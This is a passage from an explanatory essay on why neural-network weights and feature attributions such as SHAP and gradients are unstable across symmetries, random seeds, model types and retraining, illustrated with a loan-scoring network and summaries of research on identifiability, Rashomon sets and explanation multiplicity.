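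Their theorem also gives the functional dimension of these architectures, which is the largest number of independent ways in which tiny changes to the weights can change the function. It equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. The loan network has nine weights: four on the attributes, two hidden biases, two outgoing weights and an output bias of zero, so its functional dimension is 9 − 2 = 7. Each of the two lines requires three numbers, for its angle, its position and the change in slope across it, and the output bias is the seventh. The two missing dimensions are the rescalings of h₁ and h₂. Reordering the hidden units does not reduce the count, because it jumps between separate settings of the weights instead of changing them gradually.

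In larger networks, rescaling accounts for only a small share of the weights. The credit-scoring network that Sudjianto and colleagues trained, with 35 attributes and four hidden layers of 40 units, has 6,401 weights if it has one output. Its architecture has a maximum functional dimension of 6,241, so rescaling accounts for 2.5 per cent of the total. The functional dimension can be lower at particular settings of the weights.

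### Where the function leaves weights free

If a network's weights lie in an open set of identifiable weights, they remain identifiable after any small enough change. But an open set can be a small part of all possible weights. Grillo and Montúfar use "most" in their paper's title to refer to architectures, and they list the size of the identifiable region as an open question.

In other regions, the weights can vary much more without changing the function, often because some units never switch off. In the earlier variant of the loan network with biases of +10, both units are active for anyone with less than $100,000 of debt, so the effects of debt cancel. Changing the debt weights from −1 and +1 to −0.5 and +0.5, or to zero, would leave these applicants' scores the same but would lower Garson's importance score for debt from 50 per cent to 33 per cent or zero, respectively.

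The loan example works only for a limited range of applicants, but in deeper layers the same thing can happen for all inputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a second-layer unit with only positive weights and a positive bias is always active. Two such units can exchange parts of their incoming weights and, with matching changes to their outgoing weights, keep the same combined effect.

Sussmann showed that a tanh network without superfluous units has essentially unique weights. Grillo and Montúfar used a pair of always-active units to show that this does not hold for ReLU networks. They call a network minimal if its function cannot be computed by a network with the same number of layers, fewer hidden units and no wider layers. They constructed minimal ReLU networks whose weights can vary continuously in at least two directions beyond rescaling without changing the function. These networks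 fill an open set, so they are not rare coincidences. The construction works for architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least four units in the last hidden layer, and at least two in every other layer, including the input and output.

Training does not necessarily remove this freedom. Gegenfurtner and colleagues studied gradient flow, which is idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For an always-active unit, they prove that the sum of the squared outgoing weights, minus the squares of the incoming weights and the bias, keeps its starting value as long as no weight changes sign. The seed determines that starting value, so the balance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can depend on the seed as well as the data.

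They also found a symmetry that can affect a threshold in the first layer, where weights still attach directly to named attributes. Suppose a network with two hidden layers computes

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2)

a₂ = max(0, x₂ − 1)

h = max(0, a₁ − a₂ − 1)

The network's function does not determine the threshold of the unit a₁, which appears to represent income above $20,000. The unit h is zero unless a₁ exceeds 1, which requires an income above $30,000. Changing the bias of a₁ from −2 to −3 and the bias of h from −1 to 0 therefore leaves h the same for every applicant, though a₁ now represents income above $30,000. A threshold of $10,000 also works, with a bias of −2 in h. The threshold can be changed in this way when every second-layer unit has a positive weight on the same first-layer unit, negative weights on all the others, and a negative bias.

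For networks with two hidden layers (three layers of weights), Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a complete test of whether the weights are identifiable, if the first hidden layer has at least two units and no more units than inputs. Apart from negligible special cases, the weights are unidentifiable exactly when the network contains the pattern just described, a second-layer unit whose incoming weights and bias are all negative, or one whose incoming weights and bias are all positive. The all-negative unit is never active, so its outgoing weights can be anything. For these networks, a computer can also decide in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the network) whether two settings of the weights compute the same function.

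Because the test depends only on signs, it is possible to estimate how common identifiable weights are. If one picks weights at random from a ball around zero, the share that is identifiable lies between

1 − n₂/2^(n₁) − n₁/2^(n₁n₂) and (1 − 1/2^(n₁+1))^(n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of units in the two hidden layers. With two units in each layer, the share is between 38 and 77 per cent. With ten in each, it is between 99.0 and 99.5 per cent. With ten in the first layer and a thousand in the second, the bounds are about 2 and 61 per cent, because among so many units some are likely to have weights that all share a sign. Trained weights are not random draws, so these figures describe the space of possible networks, and a bank's own model could be on either side.

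Grigsby and colleagues estimated functional dimension for networks with random starting weights. Their experiments indicate that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 as networks get deeper, and rises towards 1 as layers get wider and the number of inputs grows. Checking a deep network one piece at a time is not enough to establish that it is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that in some networks with three hidden layers, each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the combination of all three is not.

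### Networks with different layouts

The results so far are about networks with the same layout, but networks with different numbers of layers can also compute the same function. For example, max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) has two hidden layers and max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) has one. Both return 0 when x is below 0, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1.

Zhang and Bölcskei describe all such equivalences by translating networks into Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In this logic, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x or y" is min(1, x + y), which a network can compute as 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y). A network with whole-number weights, and with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, corresponds to a formula in the logic. Chang had already proved that if two formulas always have the same truth value, one can be turned into the other by applying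 the logic's axioms a finite number of times. Zhang and Bölcskei show that, apart from degenerate cases, two networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms convert one into the other. Extended sets of axioms cover fractional and arbitrary real weights.

One axiom states that y + max(0, x − y) and x + max(0, y − x) both equal the larger of x and y. A network can use either formula. Its ReLU unit is active when x is larger in the first version and when y is larger in the second, so the unit can have opposite roles in networks that compute the same function.

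If the layout can vary, many more rearrangements are possible than reordering and rescaling. This doesn't contradict the identifiability theorems, which assume a fixed layout. A lender who refits the same model every year usually keeps its layout, so the theorems are more relevant to that case.

### What the symmetries leave unchanged

A single weight has no fixed meaning under these symmetries, but rescaling leaves some combinations of weights unchanged. The product of the weights along the path from income through h₁ to the score is 1 in both the original loan network (1 × 1) and the rescaled one (10 × 0.1). Grillo and Montúfar mention work by Stock and Gribonval that describes ReLU networks by their paths for identification. Rescaling also preserves the ratio of two weights into the same unit, since 1 to −1 is the same ratio as 10 to −10.

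For a network with one hidden layer, the main cases are as follows.

| Quantity | Reordering | Rescaling | Cancelling sign flips | Mixing always-active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One incoming weight | moves with its unit | changes | changes sign | can change |
| Ratio of two weights into one unit | moves with its unit | same | same | can change |
| Product along one path | moves with its unit | same | changes sign | can change |
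| Sum of products over all paths from one attribute | same | same | same | same |
| Input gradient | same | same | same | same |

The sum over all paths is Olden's importance score, and none of the changes in the table alter it. But a score that doesn't depend on how the weights are written can still describe an attribute's effect poorly. Olden's score of zero for debt in the original loan network is an example.

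Pizarroso and colleagues reported that Olden's scores depend heavily on a network's starting weights. Reordering and rescaling cannot be the cause, because, as the table shows, neither changes the sum. The scores most likely differed because the networks computed somewhat different functions.

If a network is identifiable, a convention can settle the remaining choice of weights. The lender could scale every unit so that its largest incoming weight is 1 or −1, then sort the units by their debt weights. Any two-unit network that computes the original loan function would then have the same weights. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* proposes choosing one standard set of weights from each equivalent family in roughly this way.

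*Symmetries of Neural Networks* also raises a deeper objection to interpreting individual units. In a purely linear network, one can mix the hidden units with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer. If nonlinear networks had a similar freedom, a network with a unit that represents a particular person's face would have equivalents in which no single unit does, and finding the face in one unit would be luck. The page presents the nonlinear case as a hunch, and the theorems limit where it can apply. Any network that computes the same function as an identifiable ReLU network and has the same layout also has the same units, up to scale. The objection is much stronger for always-active units and for the query and key tables in attention, where such mixing is possible.

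Symmetry rules out a stable interpretation of any single raw weight. But in identifiable networks, the function determines the weights up to symmetry, so symmetry alone does not show that the weights have no stable interpretation.

However, the theorems assume that we know the function exactly at every input. The person who recovered the loan network's weights could ask about any applicant, including people with more debt than income. If nobody in the lender's files had more debt than income, h₁ would never switch off for anyone on file, and someone working only from those files would have no change of slope to locate its boundary.

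## Different functions that fit the same data

The third premise is that different functions can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers test this by keeping the training data the same and changing only the random seed or the type of model.

### Two attributes that always match

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once as the applicant states it (x₁) and once from tax records (x₂). For everyone in its files, the two figures match. If the best-fitting score is simply the income, then

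score = c × x₁ + (1 − c) × x₂

fits equally well for every value of c. At c = 1 the model relies only on stated income, and at c = 0 only on tax records. At c = 3 the formula is 3x₁ − 2x₂, so a higher income on the tax record lowers the score. Nothing in the data determines c, however many such files the lender collects.

The choice of c matters when an applicant states an income of 5 but has a tax record of 3. The applicant scores 5 if c is 1, 3 if c is 0, and 9 if c is 3.

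The model here is linear, and each weight belongs to a named attribute, so hidden layers are not the cause. The proof Lipton cited that linear models have a unique solution excludes duplicated attributes for this reason.

If the lender fits the model by gradient descent, the seed determines c. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, the two weights always receive the same adjustment, so the difference between them never changes. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 differ by 0.4, so training ends at 0.7 and 0.3, the only pair that differs by 0.4 and adds up to 1.

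A penalty on large weights can remove this dependence on the seed. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest at c = 0.5, so it always divides the weight equally. This answer is unique and stable because of the penalty, so it is not evidence that the two records matter equally. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for every c between 0 and 1, so it does not determine c within that range.

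Attributes that are only correlated cause a milder version of the same problem. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) derives how far a weight in ridge regression can move if the objective may rise by up to ε above its minimum. The range is wider when the attribute is correlated with another. For two attributes with a variance of 1, a correlation of r and a negligible penalty, the weight can move by up to √(ε/(1 − r²)) in either direction. If ε is 0.01, that is 0.10 for uncorrelated attributes, 0.23 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.71 at 0.99. At 0.99, a weight of 0.5 could therefore become negative with almost no loss of accuracy. In this setting the Shapley value changes sign whenever the weight does, so an attribute that is shown as helping an applicant under one model would be shown as hurting them under the other.

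More data helps when attributes are correlated, because it makes smaller differences in error detectable. But at a correlation of 0.99, the lender needs about 50 times as many examples to estimate a weight as precisely as it could if the attributes were uncorrelated. If the attributes always match, no amount of data can determine their separate weights.

### Rashomon sets and underspecification

The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small amount ε of the lowest achievable error. The name comes from the "Rashomon effect", Leo Breiman's 2001 term for many different models fitting the same data about equally well. He took the term from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The set can include models of different types, such as a neural network and a linear model.

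Underspecification, a term from D'Amour and colleagues (2020), means that different seeds produce models that behave differently even when the training data, type of model and training settings are all fixed. Brunet and colleagues treat it as a special case of the Rashomon effect.

Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models make conflicting predictions for individual cases. Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate could make the same mistakes, or entirely different ones and so disagree on 20 per cent of cases. *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning* (Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues, 2022) measures predictive multiplicity by taking the standard deviation of the models' predictions for each input and averaging over the inputs. Brunet and colleagues add explanatory multiplicity, in which the models' attributions differ.

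| Term | Meaning | Example with two income records |
|---|---|---|
| Rashomon set | all models with nearly the lowest error | one model for every value of c |
| Underspecification | the seed determines which of them training produces | starting weights determine c |
| Predictive multiplicity | equally good models disagree on individual cases | none in the files, but scores of 3, 5 or 9 for the new applicant |
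| Explanatory multiplicity | equally good models have different attributions | the slope for stated income is c, even for people in the files |

Heljakka and colleagues object to the word "underspecification" because it suggests that a full specification is possible. A team may fix every disagreement it has observed and still have models that differ on inputs it has never tried. The differences between seeds also depend partly on the training procedure, not only on the data. On standard image datasets, Heljakka and colleagues found that lower learning rates (smaller steps in gradient descent) and larger batches (more examples per step) were associated with smaller differences in predictions.

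### Networks that differ only in their seed

Brunet and colleagues trained 200 neural networks on artificial data with two attributes, varying only the random seed, to see how it affects attributions. They kept the best 3 per cent, six networks with validation accuracies between 93.3 and 93.6 per cent, and compared their predictions and input gradients across the range of inputs.

The networks' predictions differed most where there was little data, but the differences between their gradients followed another pattern. At one point that Brunet and colleagues highlight, the networks gave almost the same probability while their gradients pointed in very different directions. Two functions can have the same value at a point but different slopes, so a lender cannot confirm that its explanations are reliable by checking that several networks agree on an applicant's score. The nearest decision boundary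 can also move independently of the score and the gradient, which affects advice to applicants on what to change.

Brunet and colleagues examined Shapley values on three datasets from insurance and credit. Models with very similar overall performance sometimes produced inconsistent or even contradictory explanations for the same person.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any binary classifier, there is another that makes the same decisions but has almost arbitrary gradients everywhere except in a narrow strip around the decision boundary.

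Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income above 2, and debts range from 0 to 10. One possible score is income − 2, with approval for positive scores. Another is 10 + 0.5 × debt for incomes above 2 and −10 + 0.5 × debt for the rest. The second score is always positive in the first group and always negative in the second, so both scores approve the same people. But the first has a slope of 1 for income and 0 for debt, while the second has slopes of 0 and 0.5. (To make the second score continuous, one adds a steep ramp close to an income of 2.)

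Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce the second score, because the loss usually depends on the scores themselves and not only on the decisions. The theorem shows only that such a score can exist, so experiments are needed to find out how trained networks differ. Black and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their seed or in one missing training example. On German Credit, a public dataset of about a thousand loan applicants, networks with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important attributes. The researchers measured importance with input gradients, which can be computed exactly, so the differences came from the networks and not from estimation error.

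### The impossibility argument

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a May 2026 preprint by independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, builds a general argument about rankings from this kind of disagreement. Most of its experiments use gradient-boosted trees, which are models that add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it.

They define three properties that someone might want from a ranking of attributes by importance:

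- **Faithful:** if a model gives one attribute a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that attribute higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model, whatever the seed.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of attributes in order, without ties.

Suppose two equally good models disagree about the income records. Model A gives stated income the larger attribution, and model B gives it to the tax record. The argument then has three steps:

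1. A complete ranking must put one of the records first. Let it be stated income.
2. If the ranking is stable, stated income must also come first for model B.
3. If the ranking is faithful, the tax record must come first for model B, which is a contradiction.

Putting the tax record first leads to the same contradiction with model A. So no ranking can have all three properties.

The reasoning is sound, and it depends mostly on the assumption that equally good models rank the two attributes in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues support this assumption with a symmetry argument. If two attributes play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping these two inputs in a model that favours the first produces an equally accurate model that favours the second.

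Few real attributes are perfectly interchangeable, so the assumption needs to be checked case by case. Rankings are unstable when attributes are both correlated and similarly important. Correlation alone is not enough, though the preprint's subtitle suggests that it is. In data from the loan platform Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of attributes, and none of them changed order between models. Age and length of credit history, for example, had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much.

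Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The main argument needs only the assumption of opposite rankings. Other results need more axioms, including that an attribute's attribution is proportional to how often the model uses it, and some about how boosted trees divide their splits between correlated attributes. These axioms imply that the attribute the first tree happens to select gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation. This ratio is 5.26 when ρ is 0.9. In their simulations, the ratio of split counts ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees.

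Lean can confirm that a result follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real models. Caraker and colleagues treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. They have no formula for neural networks, and conclude only that the impossibility holds when training makes one attribute in each correlated group dominant and any attribute in the group can become dominant, depending on the seed.

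### How often rankings change

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of attributes with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5, and counted a dataset as unstable if any such pair came out in its less common order in more than 10 per cent of the models (at least three of the 20). By this definition, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable.

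The survey counted a dataset as unstable if it had even one unstable pair of attributes, however low both ranked. It did not measure whether the "most important feature" changed, although the preprint's introduction describes the result that way. Datasets with many attributes are also more likely to count as unstable because they have more pairs. Of the datasets with fewer than 20 attributes, 35 per cent were unstable, compared with 93 per cent of the larger ones. Caraker and colleagues believe that the true rate is higher than 68 per cent because some unstable pairs can go undetected with 20 models. It is unclear how much higher, because they give the survey's statistical power as about 60 per cent in one place and 32 per cent in another.

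Their test on neural networks used a single dataset with 30 measurements of breast tumours, which form 435 pairs of attributes. Across 20 networks, 380 pairs (87 per cent) were unstable, compared with 162 (37 per cent) for boosted trees. The "worst" perimeter and the "worst" area are almost equivalent, with a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 40 per cent of the time for networks and 48 per cent for trees. The highest possible rate is about 50 per cent, which occurs when the order is random.

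The test does not completely isolate the seed, because in the boosted-tree experiment the seed also changed which examples went into the training and test sets. When Caraker and colleagues kept the split fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. The figure for neural networks may also be partly due to changes in the split.

Other ways of measuring importance have the same problem. Permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when someone shuffles one attribute's values, was less stable than SHAP on the tumour data. With boosted trees, 91 per cent of pairs were unstable under permutation importance and 41 per cent under SHAP. Almost all the pairs unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance.

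Networks that start from the same trained weights may vary less. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on a sentiment task with five seeds. They ranked the words in test sentences by how much attention the model gave them. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.956 between seeds, but 14.5 per cent of neighbouring word pairs were unstable, including "not" and "bad". They call this evidence preliminary, and attention is a different measure from SHAP.

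### Randomness in the explainer

Some attributions change even when the network stays the same. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for most models, so Kernel SHAP, a widely used method that works with any model, estimates them by sampling. When it leaves out an attribute, it fills in the missing value from a set of background examples, so using a different set can change the explanation for the same applicant.

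Caraker and colleagues measured this effect by keeping one network fixed and running Kernel SHAP 20 times with different samples of 50 background examples. They found that 11 per cent of the pairs were unstable, compared with 87 per cent when the network changed. With 200 background examples, the figure fell to 4 per cent. The perimeter and area measurements never changed order with either sample size, so the instability in that pair came from the networks.

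In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one seed to train the model and another to choose the background sample, then varied one at a time. They tested neural networks and tree-based models on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 examples, and two large ones, with about 45,000 each. Changing the model generally caused more disagreement between explanations on the small datasets, while changing the background sample caused more on the large ones.

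A likely reason is that models trained on a large dataset differ less from one another, while a sample of 100 background examples is equally noisy whatever the dataset's size. The tumour data, with 569 examples, fit this pattern.

An explainer's randomness can greatly change its explanations, even on small datasets. In one example from German Credit, Hwang and colleagues twice explained the same confident refusal by the same network. The first explanation highlighted credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. The second highlighted savings, checking account status and credit history instead.

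A lender can reduce this kind of randomness by using more computation, for instance by including more background examples. Fixing the explainer's seed would make the explanation repeatable, but only by reusing the same random draw every time. The lender can also replace the background sample with a few representative cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs more similar, but the results could be far from those obtained with the full training data. None of these measures affects the differences between networks.

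### Averaging over models

The impossibility argument suggests giving up completeness and allowing ties. Caraker and colleagues train several models with different seeds, compute each attribute's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and average these values across the models. As the number of models grows, the averages of interchangeable attributes move closer together. Random differences between models also affect the averages less, so attributes that really differ in importance become easier to rank.

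Two averages will almost never be exactly equal, so a tie requires a statistical test. For each pair, Caraker and colleagues calculate

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

where M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, they report a tie. For the perimeter and area measurements, the average difference is about 0.15 standard deviations. With 25 models, Z is therefore about 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, which is a tie.

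Those two measurements do differ slightly in average importance, and averaging over enough models would show which ranks higher. According to a formula in the preprint, reducing the chance of a wrong order to 5 per cent takes about 120 models. In the experiment, the order flipped 45 per cent of the time with single models, 30 per cent with averages of 25, and never with averages of 50. But there were only 50 models, so if Caraker and colleagues drew them without repetition, every average of 50 used the same models and the order could not have flipped.

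Like Garson's algorithm, an average of absolute values doesn't show whether an attribute raises or lowers scores. An attribute that raises them in one network and lowers them in another still looks consistently important, so anyone who needs to know the direction of its effect also has to look at the individual signs.

A more basic limitation is that the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not the model the lender uses. If the lender's model relies only on stated income, a tie between stated income and tax records misdescribes that model, though it correctly describes what the data can establish. Caraker and colleagues accept this trade-off and recommend keeping the single-model attributions, with a warning, for tasks such as debugging.

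The lender can avoid the mismatch by making decisions with the average of all the models' scores. If the explainer uses the same background data for every model, the input gradients and signed Shapley values of the average score are the averages of the individual models' values, so the averaged explanation is faithful to the model in use. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also proposes combining models to make explanations more consistent.

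Black and colleagues combine models' decisions by voting, and the group abstains when the vote is too close. With ten models and a 5 per cent significance threshold, at least nine must agree. On seven datasets, different groups of ten models agreed on every test case where none abstained, and they usually abstained on 1 to 5 per cent of cases. Simple averaging also doubled the agreement between attributions, on average across the main measures. The lender has to train and run ten models instead of one, and someone must decide the cases where the group abstains.

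### Changing the type of model

Averaging over seeds does not help if another type of model gives a different explanation. In the single-author preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared SHAP attributions from models that made the same decisions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons, the two models' rankings of attributes had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type generally agreed well, but tree-based models often did not agree well with linear ones.

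Part of the reason is that a linear model cannot represent interactions. Its SHAP value for an attribute is the weight multiplied by the attribute's difference from its average, whatever the other attributes are. Suppose an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, both measured from their averages and unrelated to each other. For someone with education of 2 and experience of −1, the product is −2, and each attribute gets a SHAP value of −1. For someone with the same education but experience of +1, each attribute gets +1, whereas a linear model has to give education the same value for both people.

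The two types of model can still make the same yes-or-no decision for a person, because different scores can fall on the same side of the threshold. Thackshanaramana proves that the gap between the two types does not disappear with more data if the true relationship contains an interaction.

All the linear models with different values of c agree perfectly on the two income records in the data, but their SHAP attributions differ. SHAP mixes values from different people, producing combinations of stated income and tax record that never occur in the files, and the models give different outputs for those combinations. This case is a counterexample to Thackshanaramana's argument that attributions for models of the same type converge as data accumulate, because the models approach the same function.

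Differences between model types are easier to manage than differences between random seeds. A lender can choose a model type for a stated reason, such as whether it can represent interactions, and keep using it, but has no comparable reason to prefer one seed to another.

### Coarse and fine explanations

In the example with two income records, the weights c and 1 − c always add up to 1, so the data determine the effect of raising both records together but not how to divide that effect between them. For a similar reason, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting total importance for groups of correlated attributes, since a group's total can be stable even when the ranking within it changes.

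Evidence from route planning suggests that coarser explanations are often, but not always, steadier. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, choosing one stop at a time within limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi trained six variants with four seeds each and used input gradients to identify which customer and which family of inputs (such as capacity and demand, geometry or time windows) most influenced each choice.

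Networks that differed only in their random seed agreed on the most influential customer 50 to 52 per cent of the time. This is well above the 2 per cent expected from random choices among 50 customers, but too low for a dispatcher to rely on the answer after retraining. Agreement on the dominant family ranged from 63 to 99 per cent, depending on the variant.

A standard attention-based network had the highest figures, and two graph-based networks had the lowest. Those two had learned the delivery limits through penalties, instead of having forbidden choices removed. Afifi suggests that they base their decisions on more kinds of information, which makes the dominant family less clear. Because there are only a few families, some agreement is also likely by chance, so the coarse and fine percentages are not directly comparable.

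Even when the family with the largest share stays the same across seeds, it can depend on the attribution method. For the attention-based network, input gradients gave the largest share to capacity and demand. Integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, gave the largest share to time windows. Afifi tested whether disturbing the customers each method highlighted changed the network's choice, and both methods did about equally well.

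## How weights and attributions move when a network is retrained

A lender that retrains its network every year will usually get different weights each time, and often different attributions. Whether this is a problem depends on what caused the change.

### Three causes of change

One cause is randomness in training. Even if the network is retrained on last year's files, a new random seed produces a somewhat different network, as the disagreements between equally accurate models showed.

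Weights also change because this year's applicants are different people, even if income and debt affect repayment exactly as before. A fresh sample might change the linear score 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt to 0.48 × income − 0.33 × debt. These differences shrink as the sample grows, but missing data can also make rankings less stable. Caraker and colleagues simulated data with 20 pairs of highly correlated attributes, and 12 of the pairs had unstable rankings when the data were complete. With a tenth of the values missing at random, all 20 did. If a new application form leads people to leave more fields blank, the lender's rankings may become less stable even though nobody repays differently.

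The third cause is a change in the world, which researchers call concept drift. If interest rates rise, each thousand dollars of debt may make default more likely than before, and the best coefficient may change from −0.3 to −0.5. A retrained model with a coefficient of −0.5 is then correct, and an explanation that stayed the same would be out of date.

Sometimes the mix of applicants changes while the relations in the data stay the same. In the two-unit loan network, another $10,000 of debt lowers the score by 1 for applicants with only h₁ active and has no effect for those with both units active. If half the applicants are in each group, the average effect of debt is −0.5. If the group with both units active grows to 80 per cent of applicants, the average becomes −0.2, although no weight has changed.

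To separate the causes, the lender needs controls. It could train several networks on the old files with different seeds and several on random resamples of those files, then compare them with several trained on the new files. Differences between the old and new networks are evidence that the applicants or the relations have changed only if they are larger than the differences within the first two groups. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for placebo controls when a language model's behaviour changes after an update, to distinguish the effect of that update from the drift that any further training produces.

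### A bound on how far the weights move

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, worked out what determines the size of the change. Their analysis assumes fine-tuning on the new data, from the old weights θ₁ until training settles at new weights θ₂. They prove that

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L × d / γ) + C

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On the right side:

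- d is the distance between the datasets. One pairs each old example with a new one so that partners are as close as possible, then averages the distances between partners.
- L is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the old network's error can change as its inputs change.
- γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty that adds γ times the sum of the squared weights to the error during training.
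- C is a constant that is small if the new network fits the new data about as well as the old network fitted the old data.

If the examples move by an average of d, the old network's error rises by at most L × d. The error of the old weights is therefore at most about L × d above the minimum of the new error surface. Meyer and colleagues assume that the surface is bowl-shaped around this minimum. Weight decay makes the bowl rise by at least γ times the squared distance from the minimum in every direction, so weights whose error is L × d above the minimum are at most √(L × d / γ) away from it.

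For example, if L is 2, d is 0.02 and γ is 0.01, the weights can move by at most 2, ignoring C. Quadrupling the weight decay halves this limit, and quadrupling the distance between the datasets doubles it.

The proof assumes that training on a given dataset always reaches a unique minimum, which is not true of networks with hidden units. In the loan network, for example, swapping h₁ and h₂ moves the weights by a distance of 4 without changing any score. The assumption is more reasonable for fine-tuning, which starts near one minimum, than for retraining from scratch.

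The value of d also depends only on the inputs. If every applicant had the same income and debt as before but more of those with high debt defaulted, d would be zero, yet the best weights would change. The bound therefore covers a noisier or different sample, but not concept drift.

### From weights to gradients

A second bound limits the average change in the input gradient to S × ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖, where S measures how strongly the gradient responds to small changes in the weights. Meyer and colleagues average S over the inputs and over the points on a straight line from the old weights, θ₁, to the new ones, θ₂.

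S is hard to calculate for most networks. For one hidden layer, and inputs that follow a standard bell curve, they show that

S ≤ ‖θ‖ + β × φ(θ)

with both terms averaged along the same line. Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, and φ(θ) is the path norm. To calculate the path norm, one multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output, squares the products, adds them up and takes the square root. The four paths in the loan network have products of 1, −1, 1 and 1, so its path norm is √4, or 2.

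The remaining term, β, is the maximum curvature of the activation function, meaning how quickly its slope can change. ReLU has no finite β because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so the result does not apply to ReLU networks. It applies to networks that use softplus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, a rounded version of ReLU whose slope rises more gradually as β gets smaller.

Together, the two bounds imply that gradients should change less with stronger weight decay, smoother activation functions and a first network that is less sensitive to its inputs. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because two networks can have very different weights and identical gradients. Meyer and colleagues used the bounds to predict which training choices would reduce the change in gradients, then tested the predictions. They did not intend the bounds as numerical estimates.

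### What moved in the experiments

Their networks had five layers of 50 units, and they used three datasets. The WHO data describe health and economic conditions in different countries, and the task is to predict whether life expectancy is above the global median. HELOC contains loan applications with 23 financial attributes. Adult has six attributes for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000.

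For HELOC and Adult, Meyer and colleagues simulated a shift by adding random noise to the training examples. For WHO, they trained first on the years before 2012 and then on all years. This was their only natural shift, and it was mild because the new dataset included the old one.

On WHO, with ReLU and a weight decay of 0.001, the weights moved by 1.53 after fine-tuning and by 3.50, more than twice as far, after retraining from scratch. The network has about 11,000 weights, so a distance of 3.50 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.03 per weight. The gradients at the test examples moved by 0.122 after fine-tuning and by 0.150, about a fifth more, after retraining from scratch, and the ranges across trials overlapped. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the retrained networks stayed similar in the regions the test data came from.

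Retraining from scratch would probably cause larger changes in practice. Meyer and colleagues used the same starting weights for both trainings to isolate the effect of the data, because earlier work had shown that attributions change with the seed. A lender that draws new starting weights would see changes from both the data and the weights. The fine-tuning experiment also used longer training. Its first network trained for 4,000 passes through the data and the update took another 1,000, while each network in the other experiment trained for 80. The gap between 1.53 and 3.50 may therefore not be due to fine-tuning alone.

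### SmoothGrad and where the instability comes from

Small changes in gradients can still change which attributes are listed as most important. On HELOC, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, Meyer and colleagues found that the top five attributes and their signs stayed the same after retraining for only 1 per cent of test cases when they used plain gradients. The figure was 90 per cent with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input.

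Suppose an applicant to the two-unit loan network has an income of 1.5 and a debt of 0.55. The total is 2.05, so both units are active and the slope for debt is 0. If retraining changes the bias of h₂ from −2 to −2.1, the total no longer activates h₂, and the slope for debt becomes −1. The score changes only from 1 to 0.95.

This update changes SmoothGrad's result only slightly. If SmoothGrad varies the debt evenly between 0.05 and 1.05, 45 per cent of the copies have a slope of −1 before the update and 55 per cent do afterwards, so the averaged slope goes from −0.45 to −0.55.

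Other methods had exact match rates closer to that of plain gradients, with 9 per cent for Kernel SHAP and 7 per cent for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case. An exact match is also a strict test. Even with plain gradients, an average of 55 per cent of the top five attributes (between two and three) reappeared with the same sign.

The gap between 1 and 90 per cent comes from the explanation methods, since both were applied to the same networks. The average slopes around an applicant mostly matched between the old and new networks, but the slopes at the applicant's exact position did not. A changed list of reasons is therefore weak evidence that a network has started to rely on different attributes.

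However, the plain gradients gave the exact effect of a very small input change in each network, and retraining had changed that effect. But an applicant considering paying off several thousand dollars of debt may learn more from an average gradient over a wider range.

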